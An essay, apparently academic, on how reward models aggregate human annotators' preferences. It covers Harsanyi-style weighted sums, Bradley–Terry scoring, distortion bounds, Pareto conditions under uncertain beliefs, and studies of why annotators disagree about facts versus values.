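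The same problem arises between prompts, even if only one person's preferences count. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always find the best language model for a single developer from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, and the other has better spelling and style on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is better for the developer, who values the medical correction at 100 and each of the other improvements at 0.2. Training does make trade-offs between prompts. In one run of direct preference optimisation, the overall loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

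### A language model is already a lottery

A supporter of weighted sums can reply that developers don't use the reward model to choose one answer. They use it to train a language model, which is itself a lottery over answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the lottery that maximises the average score minus the penalty for drift:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{0}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

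where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the score, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The sizes of the scores therefore matter, not just their order. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write each of the three answers, and $\beta$ is 0.25. With Ann's scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, the trained model writes B, the conciliatory letter, 16.5% of the time. If B scores 0.5 instead, the share falls to 11.7%. Developers who train this way rank lotteries by expected score, even though they never asked annotators about risk.

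The drift penalty complicates this a little, because the objective as a whole violates the independence axiom. If two answers have equal scores and the starting model gives each half the time, the objective ranks keeping that even split above always giving either answer, because the split involves no drift. But developers can treat the penalty as a limit on how far the model may move, rather than as part of what they value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the two versions are equivalent for a suitable choice of limit. Within that limit, the developers are maximising expected score.

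Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough if a system writes several answers and sends the one with the highest score, but not if a language model is trained with a drift penalty. Aouad and colleagues point out that, in such training, two scores that put answers in the same order can produce different language models.

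I think the reply succeeds for the aggregator, which has preferences over lotteries. But Harsanyi's argument also applies Pareto to lotteries, so using it requires knowing how Ann and Bob rank them. Although it is reasonable to assume that they have such preferences, the developers still have to find out what they are.

### Utilities from inconsistent choices

The Bradley–Terry model seems to provide the missing numbers, since it converts how often Ann picks A over B into a difference between their scores, measured in units of the typical size of her errors. This works only if she makes some errors. If she always picks A, any sufficiently large difference fits the data about equally well.

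Sun and colleagues list the model's assumptions about annotators. Each answer has one true score. An annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two scores and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. This holds if all biases are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with the same spread. The model therefore treats differences of opinion between annotators as noise around a shared score. If each annotator has their own utilities, the noise has to come from each person's inconsistency, and comparing utilities between people requires everyone's errors to have the same typical size.

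Suppose Ann picks A over B 80% of the time, and Bob picks B over A 70% of the time. If they are equally error-prone, the log-odds give Ann a lead of 1.39 for A and Bob a lead of 0.85 for B, so the sum favours A. But if Bob was tired and his errors were twice as large as Ann's, his lead for B is 1.69 in Ann's units, and the sum favours B even though the labels are the same.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) shows why the labels can't determine both utilities and weights. In its model, annotators differ in reliability but share one reward function, and the probability of a choice depends only on the annotator's reliability times the difference in reward between the answers. Doubling every reward and halving every reliability therefore changes no prediction. This leaves one unknown scale, which is harmless when the reward function is shared. If each annotator has their own reward function,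 each has a separate unknown scale, and those scales act as weights in a weighted sum.

How often people choose an answer may also be a poor guide to how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would score the two improvements as equally large.

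Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Each took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the amounts contain a consistent signal, although the comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity being predicted. Whitfill and Slocum also object that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry, because the model assumes that the errors on each pair are logistic, not that the gaps across different pairs are.

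The payments were hypothetical, and the amounts match utilities over lotteries only for people who are neutral about financial risk. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. Rescaling one person's amounts doesn't change the preferences they represent, but when a developer adds up several people's amounts, the choice of scale determines how much weight each person gets.

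### How far pooled labels can miss the average

Pooling creates a further problem even if all annotators are equally error-prone. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study the fitted score without assuming that anyone has a utility function. Bradley–Terry can match the choice frequencies exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers could have been drawn independently. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. Otherwise, the model fits the observed frequencies as closely as it can, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. The score therefore summarizes a dataset, and reading it as average utility requires further assumptions.

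Gölz and colleagues measure how badly that reading can fail. In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the user picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $k$ is the same for everybody. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data.

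Suppose $k=5$ and there is a long list of answers. A fifth of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The rest give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, against 0.08 for any other, but it wins almost exactly half its comparisons. A tiny change to the size of the groups makes every pair split exactly 50–50. The labels are then the same whichever answer is special, so a method can do no better than choose at random, and it will nearly always choose an answer with about 2.5 times less average utility than the special one.

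This is close to the general lower bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for any method that gets one comparison per user:

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is 2.53 when $k=5$. The table shows how distortion grows for large $k$.

| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about $k/2$ | At least about $k/2$ |
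| RLHF | At least about $k$, at most of order $k^2$ | Can grow exponentially, or be unbounded |
| Nash learning | About $k/2$ | About $k/2$ |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. It doesn't use a single score, and it gives the best possible guarantee about average utility without estimating anyone's utility.

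A small example shows how limiting drift from the starting model can hurt RLHF. With $k=5$ again, 97% of users value answers X, Y and Z at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value Y at 1 and the others at 0. X has an average utility of 0.194 and Y has 0.03, and X beats Y in 71% of comparisons. But Y beats Z 3.6% of the time, while X beats Z 3.2% of the time. If annotators compare each of them with Z more than about 110 times as often as with each other, the fitted score puts Y above X. This does no harm if the model can give Z, which scores highest. But if the starting model hardly ever writes Z, the limit on drift leaves a choice between X and Y, and training favors Y, even though its average utility is less than a sixth of X's.

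These are worst cases, and the ratio depends on where zero is on the utility scale. Adding 1 to everybody's utilities changes no preference, but it reduces the ratio in the special-answer example from 2.5 to 1.11. The ratio is informative only if zero represents something meaningful, such as a worthless answer.

### What the Sign Estimator recovers

Since no method can recover average utility in every population, Aouad and colleagues restrict the populations they consider. Their Sign Estimator assumes that users' deviations from the average are symmetric. If one answer's average utility exceeds another's by $t$, the difference for an individual user is $t+e$, where $e$ and $-e$ are equally likely. A random user then picks the first answer more than half the time if and only if $t$ is positive. The majority therefore prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, so the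 estimator only has to follow the majority. Minimising the number of disagreements exactly is NP-hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation and make it steeper during training.

They also work out how strongly ordinary Bradley–Terry training discounts people with clear preferences. If utilities are linear in an answer's features and the differences in features are normally distributed, the fitted utility points in the same direction as a weighted average of the users' utilities. A user's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their chance of choosing the first answer. A choice with 50% probability contributes 0.25, while one with 98% probability contributes about 0.02.

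When Aouad and colleagues appeal to Harsanyi's theorem, they add a condition that society treats users symmetrically. They concede in a footnote that the theorem is about lotteries, while their utilities are about certain outcomes. This gap is smaller when utilities are linear, because with enough variety among the answers, the order of single answers then determines the average utility function up to its scale. Changing the scale has the same effect as changing the drift penalty. In general, though, the estimator recovers only the order of single answers, which does not determine the ranking of lotteries.

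The evidence comes from 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each would prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and Aouad and colleagues fitted a utility function to each person's probabilities. Besides lowering disagreement, the Sign Estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°. In a much more diverse version of the population, disagreement was 18.2% with ordinary training and 11.2% with the Sign Estimator. Sorting users into two groups with separate reward models helped less, and three or five groups did worse than two.

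The improvement is encouraging because the simulated users violated the symmetry assumption. But the "true" utilities came from choice probabilities, so the test assumes that choice frequencies measure everyone's strength of preference on the same scale.

### What repeated questions and abstentions add

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that anonymous preferences can't reveal the average reward. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that such labels can't even reveal why people disagree. They assume that anyone without a preference tosses a fair coin when forced to choose. The boiler case then produces the same labels as two very different populations:

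| Population | Labels for A | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% prefer A, 70% cannot choose | 65% | 45.5% | 35% | 70% |
| 65% always pick A, 35% always pick B | 65% | 45.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 65% of the time | 65% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 0% |

Developers might want to ask more questions in the first population, personalise the assistant in the second and average out the noise in the third. Forced choices from anonymous annotators give no basis for choosing among these options. Asking the same people twice measures how much of the disagreement persists, and allowing abstentions measures how many people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that their model needs both repeated questions and abstentions to determine both quantities.

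Their experiments use only synthetic data, and their abstention category also includes ties and refusals. Real annotators may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Recovering these quantities also doesn't reveal which groups exist. According to Raheja and Pochhi, identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes proposals for richer labels for the same reason.

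Repeated questions can also help to recover average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from a series for the lead of an answer that a user picks with probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^m-(1-p)^m}{m}.$$

Suppose the user compares the same pair $d$ times and picks the first answer $W$ times. With $H_m = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$ and $H_0=0$, the expected value of the estimate $H_W-H_{d-W}$ is the sum of the first $d$ terms of the series. For a user who picks the first answer 90% of the time, the true lead is 2.20. The expected estimate is 0.80 after one comparison, 1.72 after five and 2.16 after twenty.

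In the earlier case where 70% of users valued an answer at 1 and 30% at −3, the average estimate is wrongly positive with up to seven comparisons per user and correctly negative with eight or more.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. Simply averaging standard estimates can require a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. Another of their methods, which varies the number of repetitions at random, needs only a constant number on average. Developers usually collect fewer repetitions than even these methods require. For example, an early dataset from the chatbot leaderboard Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repeats of one question. The method also assumes that developers know the typical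 size of users' errors and that it is the same for everyone, so it can't resolve the case of Ann and a tired Bob.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and when developers pool labels, the weights depend partly on how many labels each group supplies. Suppose people like Ann pick letter A 88% of the time, and people like Bob pick letter B 88% of the time. If each group supplies 500 labels, the letters tie. With the same preferences, if Ann's group supplies 800 of the thousand labels, A gets 73% of the picks and leads by 0.98. If Bob's group supplies 800, B leads by the same amount.

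Developers could correct for this by limiting how many labels each person supplies or by giving frequent annotators less weight per label. Abstentions are harder to correct for. Someone who abstains loses influence only on the pairs they skip, so the group of people influencing the score changes from pair to pair, and the result may not be a weighted sum with any fixed set of weights. Even if everyone supplies the same number of labels, the scales of their utilities remain undetermined, and so do the weights.

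### Whether the sum measures welfare

Even if the developers knew everyone's utilities over lotteries and had agreed on the weights, the resulting sum might not measure welfare. Amartya Sen raised this objection in his debate with Harsanyi in the 1970s, as did John Weymark in a 1991 essay on that debate. A utility function of this kind represents how a person ranks lotteries, and the axioms don't imply that a rise from 0 to 0.5 benefits that person as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1.

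For instance, Ann's welfare might be the square of her utility, so that letter B gives her a welfare of 0.36 instead of 0.6. She would still rank lotteries by expected utility, so she would be cautious about risks to her own welfare. If Bob's welfare equals his utility, B has the higher total utility, 1.6 to 1.5, but A has the higher total welfare, 1.5 to 1.36.

In a 2016 reply, Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin imagine an aggregator who already ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare and also satisfies Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. Total welfare and some weighted sum of utilities must then rank these riskless outcomes in the same order. If the outcomes are varied enough, this requires each person's welfare to be a constant multiple of their utility, plus another constant.

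We can see why by plotting outcomes with Ann's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Outcomes with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, but if Ann's welfare is the square of her utility, outcomes with equal total welfare lie on a curve. The two rankings therefore can't match over a full range of outcomes, though they can match over just the three answers to the tenant, since doubling Ann's weight also puts A first.

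The reply is convincing for someone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions. A critic who believes that Ann's welfare really is the square of her utility can conclude that an aggregator concerned with welfare should reject one of them, such as Pareto for lotteries. A developer who infers scores from annotators' errors can't rely on either argument, because an error rate is neither a preference over lotteries nor a measure of welfare.

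### Weights that change with the prompt

A common way to set the weights is to give everyone's utilities the same range. Peitler and Schlag derive two such rules from different axioms. Both set each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, then add up the results. One rule picks the worst and best from only the currently available options, and the other picks them from all possible options.

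This choice can change the result even for the boiler letters. With A, B and C available, Ann's and Bob's utilities already run from 0 to 1, and B beats A by 1.6 to 1.5. If we remove C and rescale, Ann gives A 1 and B 0, Bob does the reverse, and A and B tie. Rescaling over all possible answers avoids this dependence on which answers are compared.

Peitler and Schlag discuss a more dramatic case from Pearce (2021). Four children get 1,001 toys under option $x$ and 1,000 under option $y$. A fifth child dies of an illness under $x$ and is cured under $y$. Rescaling over just these two options gives $x$ four points and $y$ one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and $y$ has the higher total.

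For a reward model, the menu is the set of answers to one prompt. Rescaling utilities separately for each prompt would count a mild preference about fonts as heavily as a strong preference about medical advice. If we apply Harsanyi's theorem to each prompt separately, it allows the weights to differ between prompts. But the same language model answers all the prompts, and people can have preferences about its behaviour as a whole.

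Suppose two prompts are equally common, and Ann and Bob want different answers to each:

| Prompt | Ann's gain if she gets her way | Bob's gain if he gets his way | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Who gets their way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Ann, by 3 to 2 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Bob, by 3 to 2 |

Ann and Bob each gain 1 across the two prompts, but each would gain 2 if the model did the opposite on both. Weights that vary with the prompt can therefore lead to a policy that is worse for both people, which violates Pareto for whole policies. Any fixed positive weights would avoid this.

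Fixed weights require each person's utilities to be comparable between prompts, and comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't ensure this. Sun and colleagues recommend that annotators also compare answers to different prompts. That would connect the scores across prompts, but someone who rates a good poem above a mediocre medical answer may be judging quality rather than what is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum address the stakes more directly by asking what an improvement is worth.

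A developer may still want tenants to count for more when the prompt is about a broken boiler. If this is because tenants have more at stake, utilities on a common scale already include those stakes, and extra weight would count them twice. If it is because tenants know more about how landlords respond to firm letters, the developer is giving weight to tenants' beliefs, but Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs.

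## When annotators disagree about facts as well as values

Harsanyi's theorem and Kurata and Nakamura's extension of it both assume that everyone knows the probabilities. If a lottery gives a 55% chance of the firm letter, Ann and Bob both know it. But an annotator comparing two medical answers may not know which one is true, or what will happen to a patient who follows either one.

Kurata and Nakamura study this kind of doubt in their companion paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, where each person has a single utility function but may find several probabilities plausible.

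### Agreement for opposite reasons

The paper's example has two politicians, also called Ann and Bob, who compare the status quo with a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both. The effect of the reform depends on which of two states the world turns out to be in:

| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30 | −70 | −40 |
| State B | −70 | 30 | −40 |

Ann and Bob both think the probability of state A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Each considers one policy at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high at every probability in that range. For Ann, the reform is worth 10 at a probability of 0.8 and −50 at 0.2, while for Bob these values are reversed. So neither can rank the two policies.

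Pareto doesn't apply here, but Pareto\* does. Neither politician holds the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, so under Pareto\* the aggregator must not hold this either. But the reform lowers their total utility by 40 in both states, so an aggregator that adds their utilities with equal weights prefers the status quo whatever the probability of each state, which violates Pareto\*.

With unequal weights, the same problem arises for a different reform. If Ann's weight is nine times Bob's, the reform is worth 40 to the aggregator at a probability of 0.8, and Pareto\* is satisfied for this pair. But an otherwise identical reform could have nine times the stakes for Bob, −630 in state A and 270 in state B. Its weighted total is −360 in both states, yet Bob still favours it at a probability of 0.2. A narrower range of probabilities doesn't help either. If both politicians put the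 probability of state A between 0.49 and 0.51, payoffs of 100 and −102 have the same effect.

Kurata and Nakamura call this kind of unanimity spurious. Ann won't endorse the status quo because state A may be likely, and Bob won't endorse it because state B may be likely. Ann favours the reform only if the probability of state A is above 0.7, and Bob only if it is below 0.3, so no single probability would make them both favour it.

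Economists already knew this problem from cases where people disagree about probabilities. If Ann were certain that the probability was 0.8 and Bob were certain that it was 0.2, both would prefer the reform, and even ordinary Pareto would require the aggregator to accept it despite a guaranteed total loss of 40. Pareto\* can require the aggregator to accept such a loss even when people have identical beliefs.

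### Why only two cases remain

The general theorem assumes that people's tastes are diverse, meaning that for each person there are two outcomes between which that person has a strict preference and everyone else is indifferent. Equivalently, nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant, even with negative weights.

Under this condition, Pareto\* holds if and only if the aggregator's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, and one of the following is true:

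- Everyone with a positive weight has the same single probability distribution, and the aggregator finds it plausible.
- Only one person has a positive weight, and the aggregator finds every distribution plausible that this person does.

Someone who is unsure about the facts therefore either has no influence on the aggregator's tastes or determines them alone. In either case, the aggregator may find additional distributions plausible, but adding the ordinary Pareto condition rules these out.

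The proof first shows that the aggregator must be at least as undecided about the facts as anyone with a positive weight. Suppose it ignored one of Ann's plausible probabilities. Diversity provides outcomes that matter only to Ann, and from these Kurata and Nakamura build a bet that the aggregator accepts but Ann doesn't endorse. A small adjustment gives everyone else a slight reason to refuse the bet too, which violates Pareto\*. Next, suppose two people have positive weights and we can choose a different plausible probability for each. A pair of options like the status quo and the reform, with stakes scaled to the weights, then produces another violation. We can always choose different probabilities unless both people have only one and it is the same.

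Doubt about tastes didn't cause this problem, because the theorem for lotteries lets the aggregator combine any plausible utility function of Ann's with any of Bob's. Doing the same with beliefs would mean using a probability of 0.8 for Ann's payoffs and 0.2 for Bob's, which values the reform at 10 + 10 = 20. An aggregator that considered every such combination would satisfy Pareto\*, by the same short proof as before. But it couldn't reject a reform that leaves Ann and Bob 40 worse off in total whatever happens. The companion paper's model rules out such combinations by requiring each of the aggregator's evaluations to use the same probability for everyone. That restriction is hard to object to, since state A can't be likely when evaluating Ann's payoffs and unlikely when evaluating Bob's.

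The diversity condition is a stronger assumption. If a hundred annotators' values all depend on the same ten features, their utility functions can't be independent of one another, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. Conflicts like Ann and Bob's can still arise among these annotators.

### Respecting agreement only where tastes agree

Kurata and Nakamura repair Pareto\* by limiting it to pairs of options on which people's tastes agree, meaning that everyone ranks all the possible outcomes of the two options, and all lotteries over those outcomes, in the same way. This common-taste version does not apply to the example above.

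It does apply if Ann and Bob both get 30 in state A and −70 in state B. Suppose Ann puts the probability of state A between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. The reform is then worth between −10 and 10 to Ann and at most −40 to Bob. Neither judges it at least as good as the status quo, and their agreement is genuine because they value the outcomes the same way. The aggregator can't adopt a probability of 0.8, because the reform would then look better than the status quo.

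Like the theorem for lotteries, the second theorem assumes only a no-conflict pair instead of diverse tastes. The common-taste condition then holds if and only if the aggregator's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions and, for every way of picking one plausible distribution from each person, the aggregator finds some weighted average of the picks plausible. If we pick 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, for example, the aggregator must find some probability from 0.3 to 0.6 plausible. This condition on beliefs has the same form as the theorem for lotteries, with beliefs in place of utility functions.

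Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) had done the same for ordinary Pareto in *Robust Social Decisions*. In their example, the European Commission evaluates a climate policy on behalf of two governments. The French government thinks the probability of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. Danan and colleagues also consider what would change if the French range were 10–30%. The table adds what the companion paper's theorems imply for the same numbers, assuming diverse tastes for the two unrestricted conditions.

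| Condition | Commission's range if the French range is 10–50% | Commission's range if the French range is 10–30% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Anything within 40–50% | No range works unless one government has no weight |
| Common-taste Pareto | Anything within 10–60% | Anything within 10–60% |
| Pareto\* | Must contain the whole range of one government, whose tastes alone decide | Must contain the whole range of one government, whose tastes alone decide |
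| Common-taste Pareto\* | Must contain 40–50% | Must contain some probability from 30% to 40% |

Under ordinary Pareto, overlapping beliefs are enough for both governments to count. But in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) proves that overlap may not be enough when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. If the French thought 44% most plausible and the British 46%, one government would again have no weight, even though each finds the other's figure quite believable.

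The last row matters for reward models because a single score cannot express a range of beliefs. When the French and British ranges overlap, no single probability satisfies common-taste Pareto\*. When they are far apart, 35% does. In general, a single distribution works only if it is a weighted average of the beliefs in every possible selection of one belief per person. With just two states, this means that at most one probability can lie in everyone's range. One probability can therefore represent people who clearly disagree about a fact, but not people who share the same doubt about it. Similarly, a single score for tastes existed only if annotators differed enough from each other compared with their own doubts.

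An aggregator that needs a complete ranking can start from each option's range of expected utilities and then choose how cautious to be. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent way of completing the ranking amounts to valuing each option by a mixture of its lowest and highest expected utility, where a more cautious aggregator puts more weight on the lowest. The completed ranking no longer satisfies common-taste Pareto\*.

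Common-taste Pareto\* stops applying as soon as two people differ slightly over how bad an outcome is, so Kurata and Nakamura offer a broader condition that has exactly the same implications. It applies when each person's range contains a probability at which everybody would favour the same option. People with small differences in taste can meet this condition, but the original Ann and Bob can't, because Ann needs a probability above 0.7 to favour the option and Bob needs one below 0.3.

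### Two annotators and a migraine tablet

Suppose a patient with migraines asks a chatbot whether to try a new tablet. Reply S recommends staying with the current treatment, and reply N recommends switching. Of the two annotators, Dev cares most about relieving the pain, and Erin about the patient being alert enough to drive. Neither knows whether the new tablet is stronger than the current treatment and causes more drowsiness, or is milder and causes less.

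If the tablet is strong, switching is worth 30 to Dev and −70 to Erin, compared with 0 for staying. If it is mild, switching is worth −70 to Dev and 30 to Erin. Both annotators think the chance that it is strong could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, so both press "cannot compare". These are the same numbers as in the politicians example, and Pareto\* forbids the reward model from scoring S at least as high as N.

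Now suppose the developers find a good clinical trial and tell both annotators the actual chance. If it is between 30% and 70%, both will prefer S. If it is higher, Dev will prefer N and Erin will prefer S. If it is lower, Dev will prefer S and Erin will prefer N. So although both abstained, once they know the chance they will either agree on S or disagree with each other, and they will never both prefer N.

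The labels would look the same if both annotators only wanted the patient to get the right dose but didn't know whether the dose in one of the replies was correct. Their agreement would then be real, but looking up the dose would be easier than combining their opinions about it.

Making annotators choose doesn't remove the problem. If Dev were sure the chance of a strong tablet was 80% and Erin were sure it was 20%, both would choose N. Their unanimous vote would train the reward model to recommend the switch, even though, with equal weights, switching is worse overall whether or not the tablet is strong.

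### How much annotator disagreement is about facts

The theory would matter less if annotators hardly ever disagreed about facts. We can't easily measure how often they do, because preference labels don't include reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which used mouse tracking to record how annotators read, notes that differences of opinion are hard to tell from low confidence and careless work. Annotators who re-read more tended to agree, while long, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement, but neither pattern shows whether a disagreement is about facts.

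Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes in the answers themselves. Annotators had conflicting preferences on about 39% of roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The researchers worked out ten categories of cause from 100 of these conflicts in each dataset, then had three people classify 50 more from each to test how well they agreed. A conflict could have several causes, and the most relevant ones here were:

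| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors, hallucinations and degenerate outputs | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row is mainly about facts, and even that row is mixed. Annotators may disagree about the facts because one misses an error that another notices, or both may notice it and differ over how much it matters. The table therefore suggests that most conflicts over ordinary chatbot answers are about taste. However, the researchers assigned the causes without asking the annotators, and a preference for a longer answer may rest on a belief that the extra detail is correct.

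In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators labelled online comments for a dataset on toxic language, then classified their own disagreements as errors, compatible answers that were both right, or subjective differences. They had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. Setting errors aside and counting compatible answers as agreement raised the figure to at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators interpreted a comment differently. These are hard to class as disagreements about facts or about values, because what a writer meant is a fact, but often one that nobody can check.

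In medicine, missing information seems to matter more than open scientific questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For 8,526 cases, a separate group process had already recorded what kind of uncertainty the prompt involved:

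| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

A plausible explanation is that physicians who all know the evidence is unsettled can still agree on what a good answer should say about it, but may fill in missing patient details differently. Developers can reduce disagreement slightly by writing better prompts, but the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation. How evaluative a criterion's wording is accounts for about 1%, though language models classified the wording and often disagreed with each other. Most of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians' inconsistency, which can't be measured because none judged the same case twice.

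In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), the disagreement looks more like one about values. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, when 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews revealed three coherent approaches, which put safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context first. But these approaches probably also involve beliefs about facts. A psychiatrist may put engagement first because they believe stern warnings drive people away, and evidence could change that belief. The study shows that experts can disagree this much, but three raters are too few to show how often they do.

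### Asking about facts and values separately

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label the same objects differently when asked whether an object has a certain feature than when asked whether it breaks a rule about that feature. Models trained on the factual labels therefore make errors when developers use them to judge violations. Developers who want both kinds of judgment have to ask annotators both questions.

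In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers should also treat replies about facts differently from replies about values. On a question of fact, annotators supply evidence, so developers can select them for expertise, check how well they agree and often take a majority vote. On a question of value, annotators may instead have authority as representatives of the public. They should then be a random or representative sample, and disagreement among them doesn't mean their work is bad. In Coyne's third role, annotators extend the developers' judgment to new cases. InstructGPT's developers had this in mind when they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But they also told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves it unclear whose standard to apply.

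Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions with a suitable procedure for each. This would also make abstentions easier to interpret. An annotator who doesn't know whether a dose is correct has no evidence to offer, and the developers wrong nobody by asking a pharmacist instead. An annotator who knows the facts and still can't choose between pain relief and alertness has told the developers something about values, and Pareto\* is meant to respect this kind of abstention.

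For the migraine tablet, the developers could ask which reply each annotator would prefer if the tablet were strong, and which if it were mild. Dev would choose N in the first case and S in the second, and Erin would do the opposite. The developers would then see that the apparent agreement hid a conflict of values, which they have to settle with weights. They can take the probability of each case from the trial, but they would still have to find out how much each annotator stands to gain or lose, because these choices show only which reply each one prefers.

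Pitis similarly suggests that artificial agents evaluate everyone's preferences with one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own. Desai and colleagues proposed letting people bargain on the basis of their own beliefs instead, but this gives worse results overall when the agent is better informed than the people it serves. Pitis's suggestion is sound for a fact anyone can look up, such as a dose. It is riskier when experts disagree, since the developers' view of the facts would then override everybody else's. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that such disagreement can improve accuracy on factual tasks too, for instance when experts label clinical data. Developers could therefore collect a range of probabilities from the experts and use the common-taste theorems to limit how they combine those probabilities.

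Asking annotators separate questions about facts and values doesn't guarantee that they will judge the two independently. Jafari and colleagues gave their psychiatrists a shared rubric with eight factors, but found that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk instead of distinguishing between the factors. An annotator who dislikes a reply may likewise rate its claims as less likely to be true, and the developers would then count one judgment twice.
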